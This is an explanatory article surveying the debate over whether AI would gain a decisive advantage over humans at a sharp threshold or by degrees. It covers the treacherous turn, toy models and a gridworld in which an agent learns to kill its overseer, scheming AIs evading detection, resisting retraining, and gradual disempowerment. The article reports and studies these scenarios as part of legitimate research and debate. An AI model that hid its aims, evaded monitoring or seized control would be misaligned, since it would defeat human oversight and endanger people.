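# Is there a point past which humans could no longer resist an AI, or does AI power rise by degrees?

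## What a decisive advantage is and what the dispute is about

In research on AI risk, a decisive strategic advantage (decisive advantage for short) is a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world if it tried. The holder could be a government, a company, or an AI or group of AIs whose aims conflict with people's. Writers who take that last possibility seriously disagree about how it would come about. One view is that there is a day before which people could defeat a hostile AI, or at least hurt it badly, and after which they could do neither. The other is that resistance gets a little harder each year, with no such day.

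The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom was asking whether a single AI project could end up dictating the future. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarises his answer as depending on whether the gap between the leading project and the others grows big enough. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, applies the term to AIs rather than projects, and says they have a decisive advantage, roughly, if they could kill or disempower all humans by trying. On this definition, an AI could hold a decisive advantage for years and never use it.

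### A lower bar and some higher ones

*Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) proposes a weaker notion than decisive advantage, called a major strategic advantage, which is enough superiority to pose a catastrophic risk to society. A catastrophe here means serious harm on a global scale and ten million or more deaths. The weaker notion is more suitable for some purposes because an AI could cause a catastrophe without achieving world domination. For example, an AI that killed most of humanity and destroyed itself in the same attack would never have held a decisive advantage, because it would not survive to rule.

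An AI might meet this threshold without being especially intelligent overall. Sotala points out that a person of ordinary intelligence who commands a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war, and an AI that excelled at biological warfare would not need to excel at anything else. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) has a similar middle category, "bounded" loss of control, for events that cause great damage but that people can still contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.

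Other writers define the term more strictly. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a paper about a United States that gets powerful AI before its rivals, use it to mean the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. They add that the holder would first have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below disastrous levels, which they doubt is possible. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a school of thought in which the leader can neutralise its adversaries "with little or no cost to itself". Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, counts only capabilities the holder might plausibly be willing to use. So a bioweapon that would kill 99% of humans could give a decisive advantage to a terrorist group but not to a democracy.

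Two people can agree on every fact about some future AI and still disagree about whether it has a decisive advantage. Suppose the AI would certainly win a war but would lose half its data centres. It has a decisive advantage under Bostrom's definition, but may well not under Patell and Guest's. Some of the dispute over thresholds is probably a disagreement about definitions. Bostrom's is more useful here because it separates whether the AI would win from how much it would lose.

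### Capability, the chance of winning and the cost of resistance

Three quantities should be plotted separately: how capable AI is, how likely it would be to win if it tried to take control, and how much harm human opposition could still do to it.

Takeoff usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers call a takeoff continuous if it has no large jumps and discontinuous if it does. A continuous takeoff can still be fast, because ability can climb very steeply without jumping. Bostrom's fast takeoff lasts "minutes, hours, or days", in a passage quoted in Luuk's *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI could match people soon and still improve gradually from there to far greater ability.

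Chess is a good case for seeing how capability can rise smoothly while the chance of winning does not. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* follows the ratings of the best programs from 1984 to 2018 and reports regular progress, with one notable jump in 2008 worth about four years of the usual improvement. The ratings use the Elo system, which converts the gap between two players into the share of points that each should expect. (It is one example of a contest function, a formula that turns the two sides' strength into each side's chance of winning.)

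If a program gained 50 rating points a year, to take a round figure, while the champion's rating stayed the same, its expected score per 100 games against the champion would be about 0.3 points twenty years before it drew level, 24 four years before, 76 four years after, and more than 99 twenty years after. About half of the change in results would fall within eight of the forty years, although the rating rose by the same amount every year. Someone who watched only the results would see a program that was hopeless for a long time and then fairly suddenly became very hard to beat.

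Chess machines actually improved more slowly at the lower levels of human play than this story suggests. They took about half a century to go from playing like a weak human to outranking the best. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, machines had entered the human range by 1957 at the latest, Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and the highest machine rating passed the highest human rating in 2006.

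The same game can show how resistance hurts the winner if the rules make the program pay a fine for every piece it loses, even in games it wins. A program that wins 99 games in 100 can hardly improve its chance of winning, but it still loses pawns and knights along the way and pays for them. Further improvement may reduce the fines, perhaps slowly, long after the results have stopped changing. Similarly, Patell and Guest think that a war against a peer or near-peer would probably bring the United States extremely heavy losses even if it stood a good chance of winning.

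But chess gives the program a better starting position than the world would. Both players begin with the same pieces, whereas in the world people begin with nearly all the factories, armies and power stations. Luuk makes the general point by dividing an agent's real-world effect into intelligence, knowledge and control, where control means the set of actions the agent can carry out. An agent that cannot act on the world or communicate has almost no effect, however intelligent it is, and an agent with enough authority can have an enormous effect even if it understands very little.

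Luuk also simulated software agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. In a digital setting, a "superintelligent" agent finished 8.6 times as fast as a regular one. When Luuk added ten chokepoints where agents had to wait for authorisation, the ratio fell to 2.8. The result depends partly on the set-up, since Luuk fixed the time each test takes regardless of the agent's intelligence, and a real AI might find a way around the authorisation. Still, it illustrates how the same gap in intelligence can give a much larger advantage in one environment than in another.

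The value of a lead in a fight also depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, for a given spending on each side. A small lead can do great damage when attacking is cheaper than defending, but even a large one may not help much when defending is cheaper. This is why Sotala declines to name a fixed level of skill in biological warfare at which an AI becomes dangerous, as that level depends on how good the world's defences against biological attack are at the time.

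### Leads can shrink

The word "level" in Bostrom's definition tends to obscure that power is relative. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry on a discussion site, gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, illustrate this with numbered levels of capability. AI at level 30 might dominate rivals whose AI is at level 15, but not rivals who are only slightly behind. They are writing about states and companies, but the point also applies to a contest between AI and people, because an AI's lead over people depends partly on which other AIs people can still use.

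The relative size of the two sides also matters. In a guest passage in Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. A reader objected that a team might be able to take over by overpowering the world's main armies, without outproducing the whole economy, and that a good enough thief could take what others produce. Christiano replied that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that theft would work only for a team that was better at it than everyone else. The objection weakens the case for 10,000-fold as a minimum, but a small group would still start very far behind the rest of the world.

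Those who fall behind can also act to close the gap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), sabotage, and missile strikes on data centres. In 2025, they rated AI companies' cybersecurity at about level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where the top level means a company can hold off the most serious efforts of a well-resourced state.

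The American lead in nuclear weapons after 1945 is a historical case of a shrinking advantage. Pimpale recounts that for some years only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and both sides knew this would not last. Some senior officers argued for a preventive war before the lead was lost. Dwight Eisenhower balked at the expected death toll. As the Soviet Union acquired bombers and then intercontinental missiles, the United States had less chance of striking without massive retaliation.

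Leads can also grow. Bostrom argued that if progress accelerates during takeoff, a project that starts just behind the leader may be far less capable by the time the leader reaches superintelligence. A three-month head start matters much more if takeoff lasts a week than if it lasts ten years.

### Why the shape matters

As long as people can seriously harm an AI that attacks them, it has a reason to leave them alone, even if it would win. Nuclear deterrence between states works the same way. According to Pimpale, it depends on leaders who are able and willing to strike back, weapons that survive the first strike, and a punishment that the attacker minds. The last condition is especially hard to judge for an AI. It has no cities to lose, and how much it would mind losing its data centres depends on its goals and on how many copies of itself it keeps elsewhere.

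If the damage people could do to an AI by resisting drops sharply just as the AI becomes likely to win, the AI might behave well until then and turn on people afterwards, a pattern known as the treacherous turn. If that damage falls slowly, there could be a long period when the AI would win a war but still do better by avoiding one.

How AI power grows also affects whether people can learn from mistakes. Alignment researchers, who try to give AI systems the aims their makers intend, sometimes warn that they have to get it right on the "first critical try". Carlsmith links this phrase to the first point, if there is one, at which AIs hold a decisive advantage. People could recover from a failed takeover attempt before that point and learn from it, but afterward they may be unable to do either.

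People could learn from failed attempts only if some AI made its attempt while the odds were poor. Sotala thinks this could happen, because an AI that expects a rival AI to move first may prefer slim odds now to worse odds later. If an AI's chance of winning rises slowly, there is more time for such gambles, so people are more likely to see one fail. But a failed attempt could still do terrible harm. Sotala's example of an AI that acts too early is a plan that kills hundreds of millions of people.

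The dispute is also about how much time people would have to react. A takeoff of a few days would leave no time to pass a law or build a defence. On the gradual view, weaker systems transform the world first, so people get some warning. But a slow shift may also have a point of no return, and perhaps nobody would notice it at the time. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual accounts, discusses scenarios of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step without any seizure of power. One of these scenarios, Krook's, still ends in a tipping point at which humanity loses control of society to AI systems.

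There are three positions on this question. The threshold view is that at some level of capability an AI, or several acting together, goes from probably losing to almost certainly winning, and human opposition stops mattering at about the same time. The gradient view is that an AI's chance of winning rises gradually while human resistance hinders it less and less, so no single date divides safety from defeat. The third view is that progress can be steady and still leave one side with a decisive lead, which Daniel Kokotajlo defended in a 2019 essay listed as further reading in the EA Forum entry. These positions can partly be combined. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, observed that an AI might build up power slowly for years and then, already strong, find a way to increase it abruptly.

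## The case that there is a threshold

Most arguments for a threshold go back to the treacherous turn, which Bostrom described in chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*. The chapter asks whether doom is the default outcome of building a superintelligence, and Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a philosophy blog that worked through the book, called it the book's most important chapter. Bostrom uses the treacherous turn to explain why testing an AI first and releasing it only if it behaves well might not prevent that outcome.

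He starts from an AI whose goals conflict with people's, so it could get more of what it wants with them out of the way. While the AI is weak, people can switch it off or change its goals, so it does best by cooperating. Once it is too strong for them to stop, it does best by striking. If all three premises hold, good behaviour while the AI is weak is poor evidence about its goals, because a hostile AI and a friendly one would both behave well.

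Bostrom adds that a weak AI will behave better as it gets smarter. Researchers therefore see safety improve with intelligence, get excellent results from a last careful test in a sealed environment, and let the AI out. But past what he calls a pivot point, greater intelligence makes an AI more dangerous.

There may be more than one threshold. *Treacherous Turn*, an Alignment Forum entry, separates the level at which an AI can take what it wants by force from the level at which it can resist being shut down or given new goals. An AI that had copied itself beyond its developer's reach might be able to resist long before it could take what it wants by force. A shorter entry by plex, also titled *Treacherous Turn*, describes an AI that turns against humans once it can pursue its real objective "without risk". That condition is stricter than being likely to win, because the AI must also face little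 risk from human resistance.

### Armstrong's shopkeeper

Stuart Armstrong, in *A toy model of the treacherous turn*, restated the argument as a simple video game so people could examine it without words like "autonomy" or "consciousness". The agent, L, wants hearts. The controller, a shopkeeper called S, wants crystals and owns a machine that makes hearts. When L drops a crystal into the shopkeeper's hole, S gives it hearts in return.

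L would do better by running the machine itself, so S, the shopkeeper, surrounds the machine with ice and keeps a button that kills and resets L, with a large loss of hearts. A bow somewhere on the map shoots arrows that can break the ice and kill S. S cannot just forbid the bow, because L needs it to reach crystals that are also behind ice.

Armstrong points out that these precautions make misbehaviour harder but also make it worse when it happens. Without the ice and the button, L could walk over to the machine and take hearts, but now it can get the most hearts only by killing the shopkeeper first.

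L can turn only if it is able to overcome S, knows that it can, and wants to. S must also be unaware of this, and L must know that S is unaware. So the point at which L turns depends on what each side knows and on how strong L is. In the game, S could stay safe with a rule against bringing the bow within range, but Armstrong thinks a realistic world would offer far too many possible weapons for such a rule to work.

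He also describes how L might learn to hide its aims without setting out to deceive anyone. Suppose S copies the versions of L that please it most and shuts down any version it catches being rude to other agents. If being a little rude helps L collect crystals faster, the most successful versions will be rude in ways that S cannot detect. Later versions can then use the same concealment for dangerous aims. The story depends on seven assumptions, and the order of events matters because S would immediately switch off an agent that became dangerous while S could still read its motives.

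Trazzi's *A Gym Gridworld Environment for the Treacherous Turn* turned the game into a working program. Each episode lasts 200 steps. For the first 100 steps the agent has a bow that kills the shopkeeper half the time, and for the last 100 it has one that never fails. The agent earns 1 point for collecting a heart, loses 10 for shooting at the shopkeeper without killing him, and loses 100 for using the machine while he is alive. The expected penalty for a shot with the first bow is therefore 5 points, or five hearts.

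After 2,000 episodes the agent had learned to deliver crystals for the first half of each episode, then kill the shopkeeper and take over the machine in the second half. But Trazzi acknowledges that the agent never modelled the shopkeeper or concealed anything. It also learned when to attack by trying again and again, which an AI facing real people could not do. A commenter thought the result better fitted a rival prediction by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who expects a "sordid stumble" in which an AI with bad values gives itself away before it is any good at deception.

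The agent's weapon also improves in a single jump, so the program does not show what would happen if the odds rose slowly. Trazzi expected the same result in that case, because the agent would still pick whichever of two behaviours had the higher expected reward, however many levels of capability there were. That seems right, and it means that a gradual rise in an AI's chance of winning could still produce a sudden change in what it does, although the odds at which it would attack depend on how heavily it weighs failure.

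### Before and After

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, built their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* around a similar divide, between what they call Before and After. Before, an AI cannot kill everyone or stop people from changing its goals. After, an AI that tried to kill everyone would succeed, so people survive only if it never tries. The book's online supplement applies the same division to several AIs acting together.

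The supplement gives the example of someone who is thinking of making a co-worker, Bob, dictator of the country. They could first make him mock dictator of a town and see whether he abuses the position. But the townspeople are watching, and they can still beat him up and deny him the real job. In the town, Bob has nothing like the option of using the army to intimidate parliament, so his good conduct there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

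Researchers might try to get around this by reading the AI's mind, or by fooling it into thinking it could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that both methods rely on a theory of how AI minds work, and that nobody can test the theory on an AI that really could take over until one exists. The AI's mind may also change a great deal as it becomes superintelligent.

The book compares AI to space probes, which engineers can test on the ground but may be unable to repair after launch. Adler notes in a review of the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the penalty for failure is much less severe for a spacecraft. A team that fails to land one can spend a few more years and hundreds of millions of dollars on another attempt.

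A threshold doesn't require a sudden jump in capability. MIRI staff defending the book have used the example of a ruler who gives his general only one new soldier a day and thinks this means the general can never stage a coup. The army grows gradually, but at some point it becomes large enough for a coup to succeed. What the ruler learned about the general before that point may not hold after it.

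An After is easiest to believe in when the AI is extremely capable. Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence as far above people as people are above ants would probably give its holder a decisive advantage over everyone else. The book's two definitions do not cover the harder cases in between. An AI that could resist retraining but would lose a war, or would have an even chance of winning one, is no longer in Before and not yet in After.

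### Barak's series of models

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist working on alignment at OpenAI, agreed that AI could end in catastrophe but thought Yudkowsky and Soares's view was too binary. In a 2025 response to the book, he described a series of models, M1, M2 and so on, each more capable than the last, with no clear point at which one becomes superintelligent. As the models improved, people using AI would also get better at defending themselves and at researching how to control it.

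He adapted the Bob example accordingly, with many Bobs who would start out doing interns' work and later manage teams of other Bobs. One might become the real mayor of a town and then run a province. For the threshold story to be true, all the Bobs would have to seem perfectly helpful until the day they became dictators, even though they were not perfect at anything else.

Barak thought any tendency to pursue hidden aims would more likely change gradually from one model to the next, so if it grew, people would see increasingly large failures long before one that killed everybody. He doubted that a model would care only about taking over the world, identify with its successors, and lie in wait so that a later one could act. An AI that already controlled a decent-sized company, for example, could start pursuing its goals there. He was still not confident that things would go well, because he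 thought humanity might have many chances and miss them all.

He also objected to treating takeover as a single event. AIs would probably become dangerous at hacking and at making bioweapons at different times, and it was unclear how much they would have to take over. Taking over the United States would presumably be enough. North Korea might be enough too, since a hostile regime already controls it and most countries would not risk nuclear war to change that. Even a company might be enough if its power grew over time.

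Barak found only one route to a real singularity plausible, in which AIs train their own successors at ever lower cost. If one model took eight months to train and each successor took half as long as the one before, an endless series would fit into sixteen months. That is very fast but not instantaneous, and in 2025 he saw little sign that AI was heading that way.

Yudkowsky answered that the gap is between a situation in which people can learn from their failures and one in which "failure kills the observer". Even if the change from one to the other is continuous, he argued, alignment methods still have to work in both. Another participant said that fixing jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) and other current problems might teach people something about the separate problem of an AI able to take over, but that anyone relying on this has to show that the lessons carry over.

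Barak did not accept that D was separate. He thought people learn from problems A1 to An and then only have to generalise to An+1. Whether this helps depends on what changes at each step. A model might be only slightly better than the last at every task and still be the first for which a takeover is worth trying. But a new situation may not differ in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia, as someone else in the discussion pointed out.

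Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, described a case in which small steps would not help much. Suppose that every scheming AI (one that hides its aims while working towards them) above capability level X can reliably avoid detection, and that AIs can take over together only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then study only the schemers below X, which are bad at hiding, but their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. This could happen even if capability rose smoothly from X to Y. Greenblatt called this case relatively pessimistic, and it requires the schemers to be allied closely enough that the weaker ones are willing to wait. Barak agreed that scheming and collusion are among the harder things to study, but still expected work on current models to be useful, even if researchers found that the problem gets worse with scale.

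Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, agreed with Barak that progress would be fairly continuous but thought it would be too fast to give people the warning they needed. He did not expect people to catch an AI that had taken over its developer's data centre, or had won the trust of the company's leaders, before some other AI took over for good. He thought several such incidents would have given people several chances to learn.

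He also doubted that each generation of AIs would be better aligned than the last. Tests catch only some kinds of misalignment, so AIs can look better and better while the kinds that nobody can test for get worse. One of Barak's co-authors on a paper about scheming similarly expected the rate of observed misbehaviour to fall to zero, which would look like progress.

This is a serious problem for Barak's position, because he relies on failures being visible. But it also makes the threshold view harder to test, since visible failures show that alignment is not working, while a lack of them may show only that the AIs have learned to hide them. Barak called the book's view "anti empirical" for similar reasons, and asked what evidence from current AIs would change its defenders' minds. One defender said his expectations would change substantially if failure rates on safety tests were near zero,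 or if humans completely understood GPT-2 Small, an early and much smaller language model.

### Does the argument need a fast takeoff?

In *More Was Possible*, a September 2025 review for *Asterisk*, Clara Collier argued that the book depends on a fast takeoff but hardly defends the idea. She thought people would have more than one chance to align a superintelligence if progress is continuous, even if fairly fast. She added that Yudkowsky had once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but that it had spent plenty of time there.

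Max Harms, who works at MIRI, disagrees in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He compares superintelligence to an asteroid detected so late that people have only one chance to deflect it. Their experience with earlier spacecraft is relevant, but everyone still dies if the attempt fails. Time spent with weaker AIs would likewise be good practice on easier problems, but it would not provide a second attempt at the hard one. Harms also points out that Sable, the AI in the book's fictional takeover, becomes vastly superintelligent only after it controls the planet.

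Harms is right that slow progress does not by itself make a fatal mistake reversible. But the asteroid is deadly from the start, whereas Collier was asking how AIs would become deadly and what people could learn before then.

In a reply to Harms, she withdrew some of what she had said about an intelligence explosion but still thought that the book's story needed a radical break from earlier AIs. In the story, developers leave the AI, Sable, thinking for sixteen hours overnight, and it forms a workable plan to escape. She asked why lessons from existing models would not help contain Sable if it was only a stronger version of them. One of the book's defenders answered that earlier AIs in the story had also thought about avoiding retraining, and that Sable came out of three technical advances comparable to those between GPT-4 and GPT-5. On containment, he argued that safeguards fail at some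 level of intelligence, and that the past failures of talented researchers show how hard the problem is.

Collier's better objection was that taking over the world is a "two-place function". It depends on both the AI and what the AI is up against, so no particular IQ would be enough on its own. Her main example was biology. The biologists she had spoken to doubted that an AI could develop the weapons in such stories without many rounds of slow physical experiments. She expected a wide range of capability in which AIs are better than human experts but still cannot take over alone, and thought the outcome there would depend heavily on how people and other AIs responded. This does not rule out a threshold, but it means the threshold can move as the world's defences change.

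By the end, Collier and Harms were closer than the two articles suggest. Collier said she would agree that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. Harms accepted that the book had not shown that building it was certain to kill everyone.

### How sharp the line has to be

The claim about untested methods requires only that people can survive a failure in one period and cannot in a later one. The change could happen gradually, even over ten years. The methods would still be untested in the situation that matters most, but how likely they are to fail there depends on how similar the two periods are.

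Another version of the argument holds that people could lose to an AI even if the methods carry over perfectly. In an example from the Barak discussion, a model whose goals differ slightly from humanity's cannot take over, and it does mostly helpful things. A later model has goals at least as close to humanity's, but it can take over, and it gets rid of people because that serves its goals slightly better. This version does not need a sharp line either, but it assumes that small errors in a powerful AI's goals are disastrous, which is a separate claim about values.

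The claim that people get only one try is stronger. Some AIs may have middling odds of winning, between those that would almost certainly lose and those that would almost certainly win. If some of these AIs attack and fail, the survivors will learn something about AIs that are nearly strong enough to win. So the one-try claim holds only if the middle range is narrow or the AIs in it wait to attack.

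One participant in the Barak discussion expected the range to be narrow and thought a new model might skip it. He compared it to repeated multiplication, where a quantity shrinks toward zero if the multiplier is just below one and grows without limit if it is just above. The analogy holds only if an AI's power compounds in a similar way, which he did not show.

"One try" also misleadingly suggests that a single success would be enough. Another participant observed that developers who align one superintelligence may have to align a smarter one a year later, when failure would be just as fatal. They could draw on their experience of the first success, and perhaps on the first AI's help, but they would have to succeed with each new system.

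The full threshold view also holds that human opposition stops mattering at about the time an AI becomes almost certain to win. The definitions of Before and After do not establish this, because they depend on whether an attack would succeed, regardless of how much the AI would lose by attacking.

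## The case that power shifts by degrees

In an outline he posted online for comment, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett made two arguments against the idea of a decisive advantage. The first is that no AI, or united group of AIs, is likely to become strong enough to win a war against humans while humans are still in charge. The second is that even an AI that would certainly win might do better by trading with them.

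His version of the gradient view is hopeful, with AIs slowly becoming the most powerful parties in the world while people go on living well among them. In a pessimistic version, power shifts just as slowly, but people end up with no say in what happens to them, and perhaps without enough to live on.

### Why an AI might never take over

Barnett accepted the first half of the treacherous turn, in which a weak AI hides how far its values differ from people's, but not the attack that follows. He expected AIs with strange values to keep trading, compromising and obeying laws, as people with conflicting aims do now. Because those laws would develop from today's, people would probably keep substantial legal rights and perhaps a good deal of wealth from their investments, even if they came to have little power relative to the AIs.

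His evidence against a single winner was how wealth is now distributed among individuals, power among nations and revenue among companies. Most of these roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few holders have far more than everyone else, but a single holder rarely has more than about 80% of the total.

But a party can win with much less than 80%. Coup plotters may command only a small part of the army and still succeed because the rest stays in barracks. Barnett's comparison is good evidence that very concentrated power is rare, but weaker evidence that nobody could seize it.

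Some people expect AIs to cooperate so well that they in effect merge into one agent. Barnett replied that the ability to coordinate comes in degrees. If it improves step by step, power will concentrate step by step too, and people can pull back when they see the harm. He expected people to hand over control when AIs coordinated only modestly better than humans. He also doubted that copies of one AI would automatically side with each other. Rival developers train different models and adapt them in different ways, and even an exact copy might care more about itself than about the other copies.

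An AI considering conquest would have to compare it with getting very rich under the law. War uses up resources and might fail, and most economic work on war implies that rational parties who are open to compromise do better by settling. Barnett thought this held even against weak opponents, because people too weak to resist an AI are no threat to it, and it would gain little by defeating them.

He put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next fifty years at perhaps 10%, and thought it might be considerably higher in the very long run. One commenter asked whether he meant fifty calendar years or fifty subjective ones. If AIs think much faster than people, the world could go through fifty years' worth of change in far less time.

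### What the replies added

Another commenter asked why Barnett had left biological species out of his comparisons. Humans dominate other species without ever having acted as a united group. The example suggests that people could lose their power to AIs that never stop competing with one another.

The same commenter doubted that people would act to prevent harms they could see. Governments have long known about climate change but have struggled to limit it. The dangers of COVID-19 were visible in January 2020, and the United States still effectively banned testing. Nuclear powers keep missiles ready to launch on warning, although everyone knows the risk. The commenter expected dangerous AI to arrive over a few years and people to waste most of that time.

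These examples show that people can notice a harm without stopping it, and Barnett's argument about coordination depends on their doing both. The commenter was choosing failures, though, so the examples don't show that people never act in time.

The commenter argued that a war on Earth that set an AI back fifty years might matter little to it if it could build structures around the Sun to collect solar energy. People could also threaten the AI indirectly for as long as they could build new AIs with different goals.

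The commenter's last point was about who would have armed force in Barnett's system of law. Historically, those with force have often taken what others owned, or taxed it heavily. This is a problem for the claim that weak people are not worth attacking, because people who pose no threat may still own things worth taking.

A third participant worried about the reverse case, in which people take the AIs' property. Suppose AIs could own property but not vote, and within a few years held more than 95% of the world's capital. Human governments might well seize it. Giving the AIs a political voice instead could mean abandoning one person, one vote, which would be more like an abrupt deal than a gradual change to existing institutions. Barnett agreed that this was a real problem, and a better reason to expect violence than the ones he had set out to answer. He hoped that flexible institutions could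 treat AIs fairly enough that the AIs would have no reason to overthrow those institutions.

Barnett was also content to leave any later takeover to "our smarter descendants". When a commenter asked how he knew they would still have a solution once AIs were in control, he said he did not know, but thought that problems that were neither imminent nor clearly inevitable were usually better left to people who would understand them better. That may be sensible, but a point of no return could still come later, and the approach works only if whoever is in charge by then still wants to help people.

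### One cut or a cut every year

In a separate online discussion, two participants disagreed about whether the loss of control would stop. One expected AIs with slightly wrong goals to gain money and influence openly, and people to tolerate this because the AIs were so useful. The other asked why people would not train competing AIs that took no share for themselves. The first replied that perfect alignment is probably unattainable, so the replacements would also drift away from people, only more slowly. The second thought mostly aligned AIs could help improve alignment further, so that the loss would happen once and not continue.

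If people lose 10% of their control once and no more after that, they keep 90%. If they lose 2% of what remains every year, they have about 82% after ten years, 36% after fifty and 13% after a hundred. Nobody can really measure control in percentages, but in the second case the largest yearly loss is the first, at only two points, and people never have a better reason for alarm than they had the year before.

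### Christiano's two stories

Paul Christiano's 2019 post *What failure looks like* described how such a decline might happen. He thought catastrophe would probably not take the form of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its makers, although he said a fast enough takeoff would bring his expectations closer to that picture.

His first story depends on some goals being easier to measure than others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because there is no quick result to check. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it will help people win Bob's vote more than it will help him decide whether Alice deserves it.

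Christiano expects institutions to fall back on measures that stand in for what people want. Police forces, for example, would use AI to reduce complaints and make the public feel safe. Eventually the AI would do so by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Investors would own increasingly profitable companies and try to do good with the money, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded. For a while, people would spot these problems and choose better measures. But as the world became more complicated, choosing measures would also become too hard for human reasoning, and people would have to leave it to trial and error.

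There might never be a moment when most people agreed that things had gone wrong. They would be getting richer for a while, and there would be respectable arguments that AI systems' goals were no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. States that slowed down would quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

The second story ends suddenly. Training favours systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well because doing so gains it more influence. At first such systems would earn money for their owners and give sensible advice. Occasionally one would fail badly; an automated company might run off with the money, for example. But if people became good at stopping small failures early, they might never see a medium-sized one.

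Meanwhile, society would come to rely so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. From then on, influence-seeking systems would have more to gain from holding power after a breakdown than from cooperating. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might start the breakdown. A few systems would go wrong, which would make the shock worse and push others into conditions their training had not covered. In a quieter version, military leaders would one day give an order and find that it was not carried out.

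This resembles a treacherous turn, but the systems don't need to plot together, because the same change in circumstances alters all their incentives at once. It also has a threshold, which depends both on how much people rely on automation and on what any one AI can do. Once AIs were good enough to run banks and power stations, the danger would keep growing as more banks and power stations adopted them, even if AI abilities didn't improve for ten years.

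### How people could lose influence without a breakdown

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, gave a fuller account of a slow decline that needs no final breakdown. They start from the idea that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. People control these systems visibly through votes and purchases, and less visibly because the systems can't work without human labour and thought. AI could remove that dependence.

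In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and labour's share of output has stayed near 60% for over a century. So the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages and therefore their power as customers. Companies that insist on human oversight lose business to companies that do without it. Workers and employers also stop investing in skills that AI looks likely to replace, so the replacement happens sooner.

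The warning signs could be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise early in automation and then collapse before it is complete. Until quite late, someone who judged by pay alone would think the change was going well.

In their argument about culture, Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as competing to spread. In the past, a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AIs that produce and pass on material could sustain such a belief without human followers. The paper's early and mostly harmless example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in training data. A few lines of prompting could later bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

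States depend on people for taxes, administration and force. If a government mistreats its soldiers' families too badly, the soldiers may stand aside during a revolt. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by AI profits with today's oil states, which can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and depend less on everyone else. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders out of conscience, and AI surveillance might let a government stop a protest before it had any effect.

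People might try to use one of these systems to repair another, for instance by having the state tax AI companies and share out the money, but they would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies that profit from replacing people could also spend some of the profits on changing laws and public opinion. The authors make these points in reply to the objection that people would notice the shift in power and coordinate to stop it.

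Kulveit's group distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The relative kind is very close to the future Barnett hopes for, in which people have property and comforts but little power compared with AIs. He and Kulveit's group disagree about whether laws would go on protecting people who could no longer enforce them.

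David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, drew a historical comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet it mostly had no part in the huge new source of wealth that emerged. Kings likewise went from absolute rulers to figureheads. The comparison partly supports Barnett, since the British monarchy still has its palaces. But the new rulers were humans who needed the same food, land and air as the old ones, and had no reason to make the country unlivable.

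### Would people really put up with it?

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, most of the feedback makes things worse for people. Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects to this in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He thinks Kulveit's group and other gradualists treat the public as onlookers, even though disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers recently went on strike for rules on AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may make it easier for them to organise.

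He also expects the outcome to differ between countries. The European Union has stronger protections for workers, and the Chinese Communist Party has tighter control over how companies deploy AI, so he thinks a single worldwide slide is unlikely. People might also react to the expectation of transformative AI strongly enough to change how AI develops before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls this a social singularity, and it would be a sudden, human-caused break in an otherwise gradual process.

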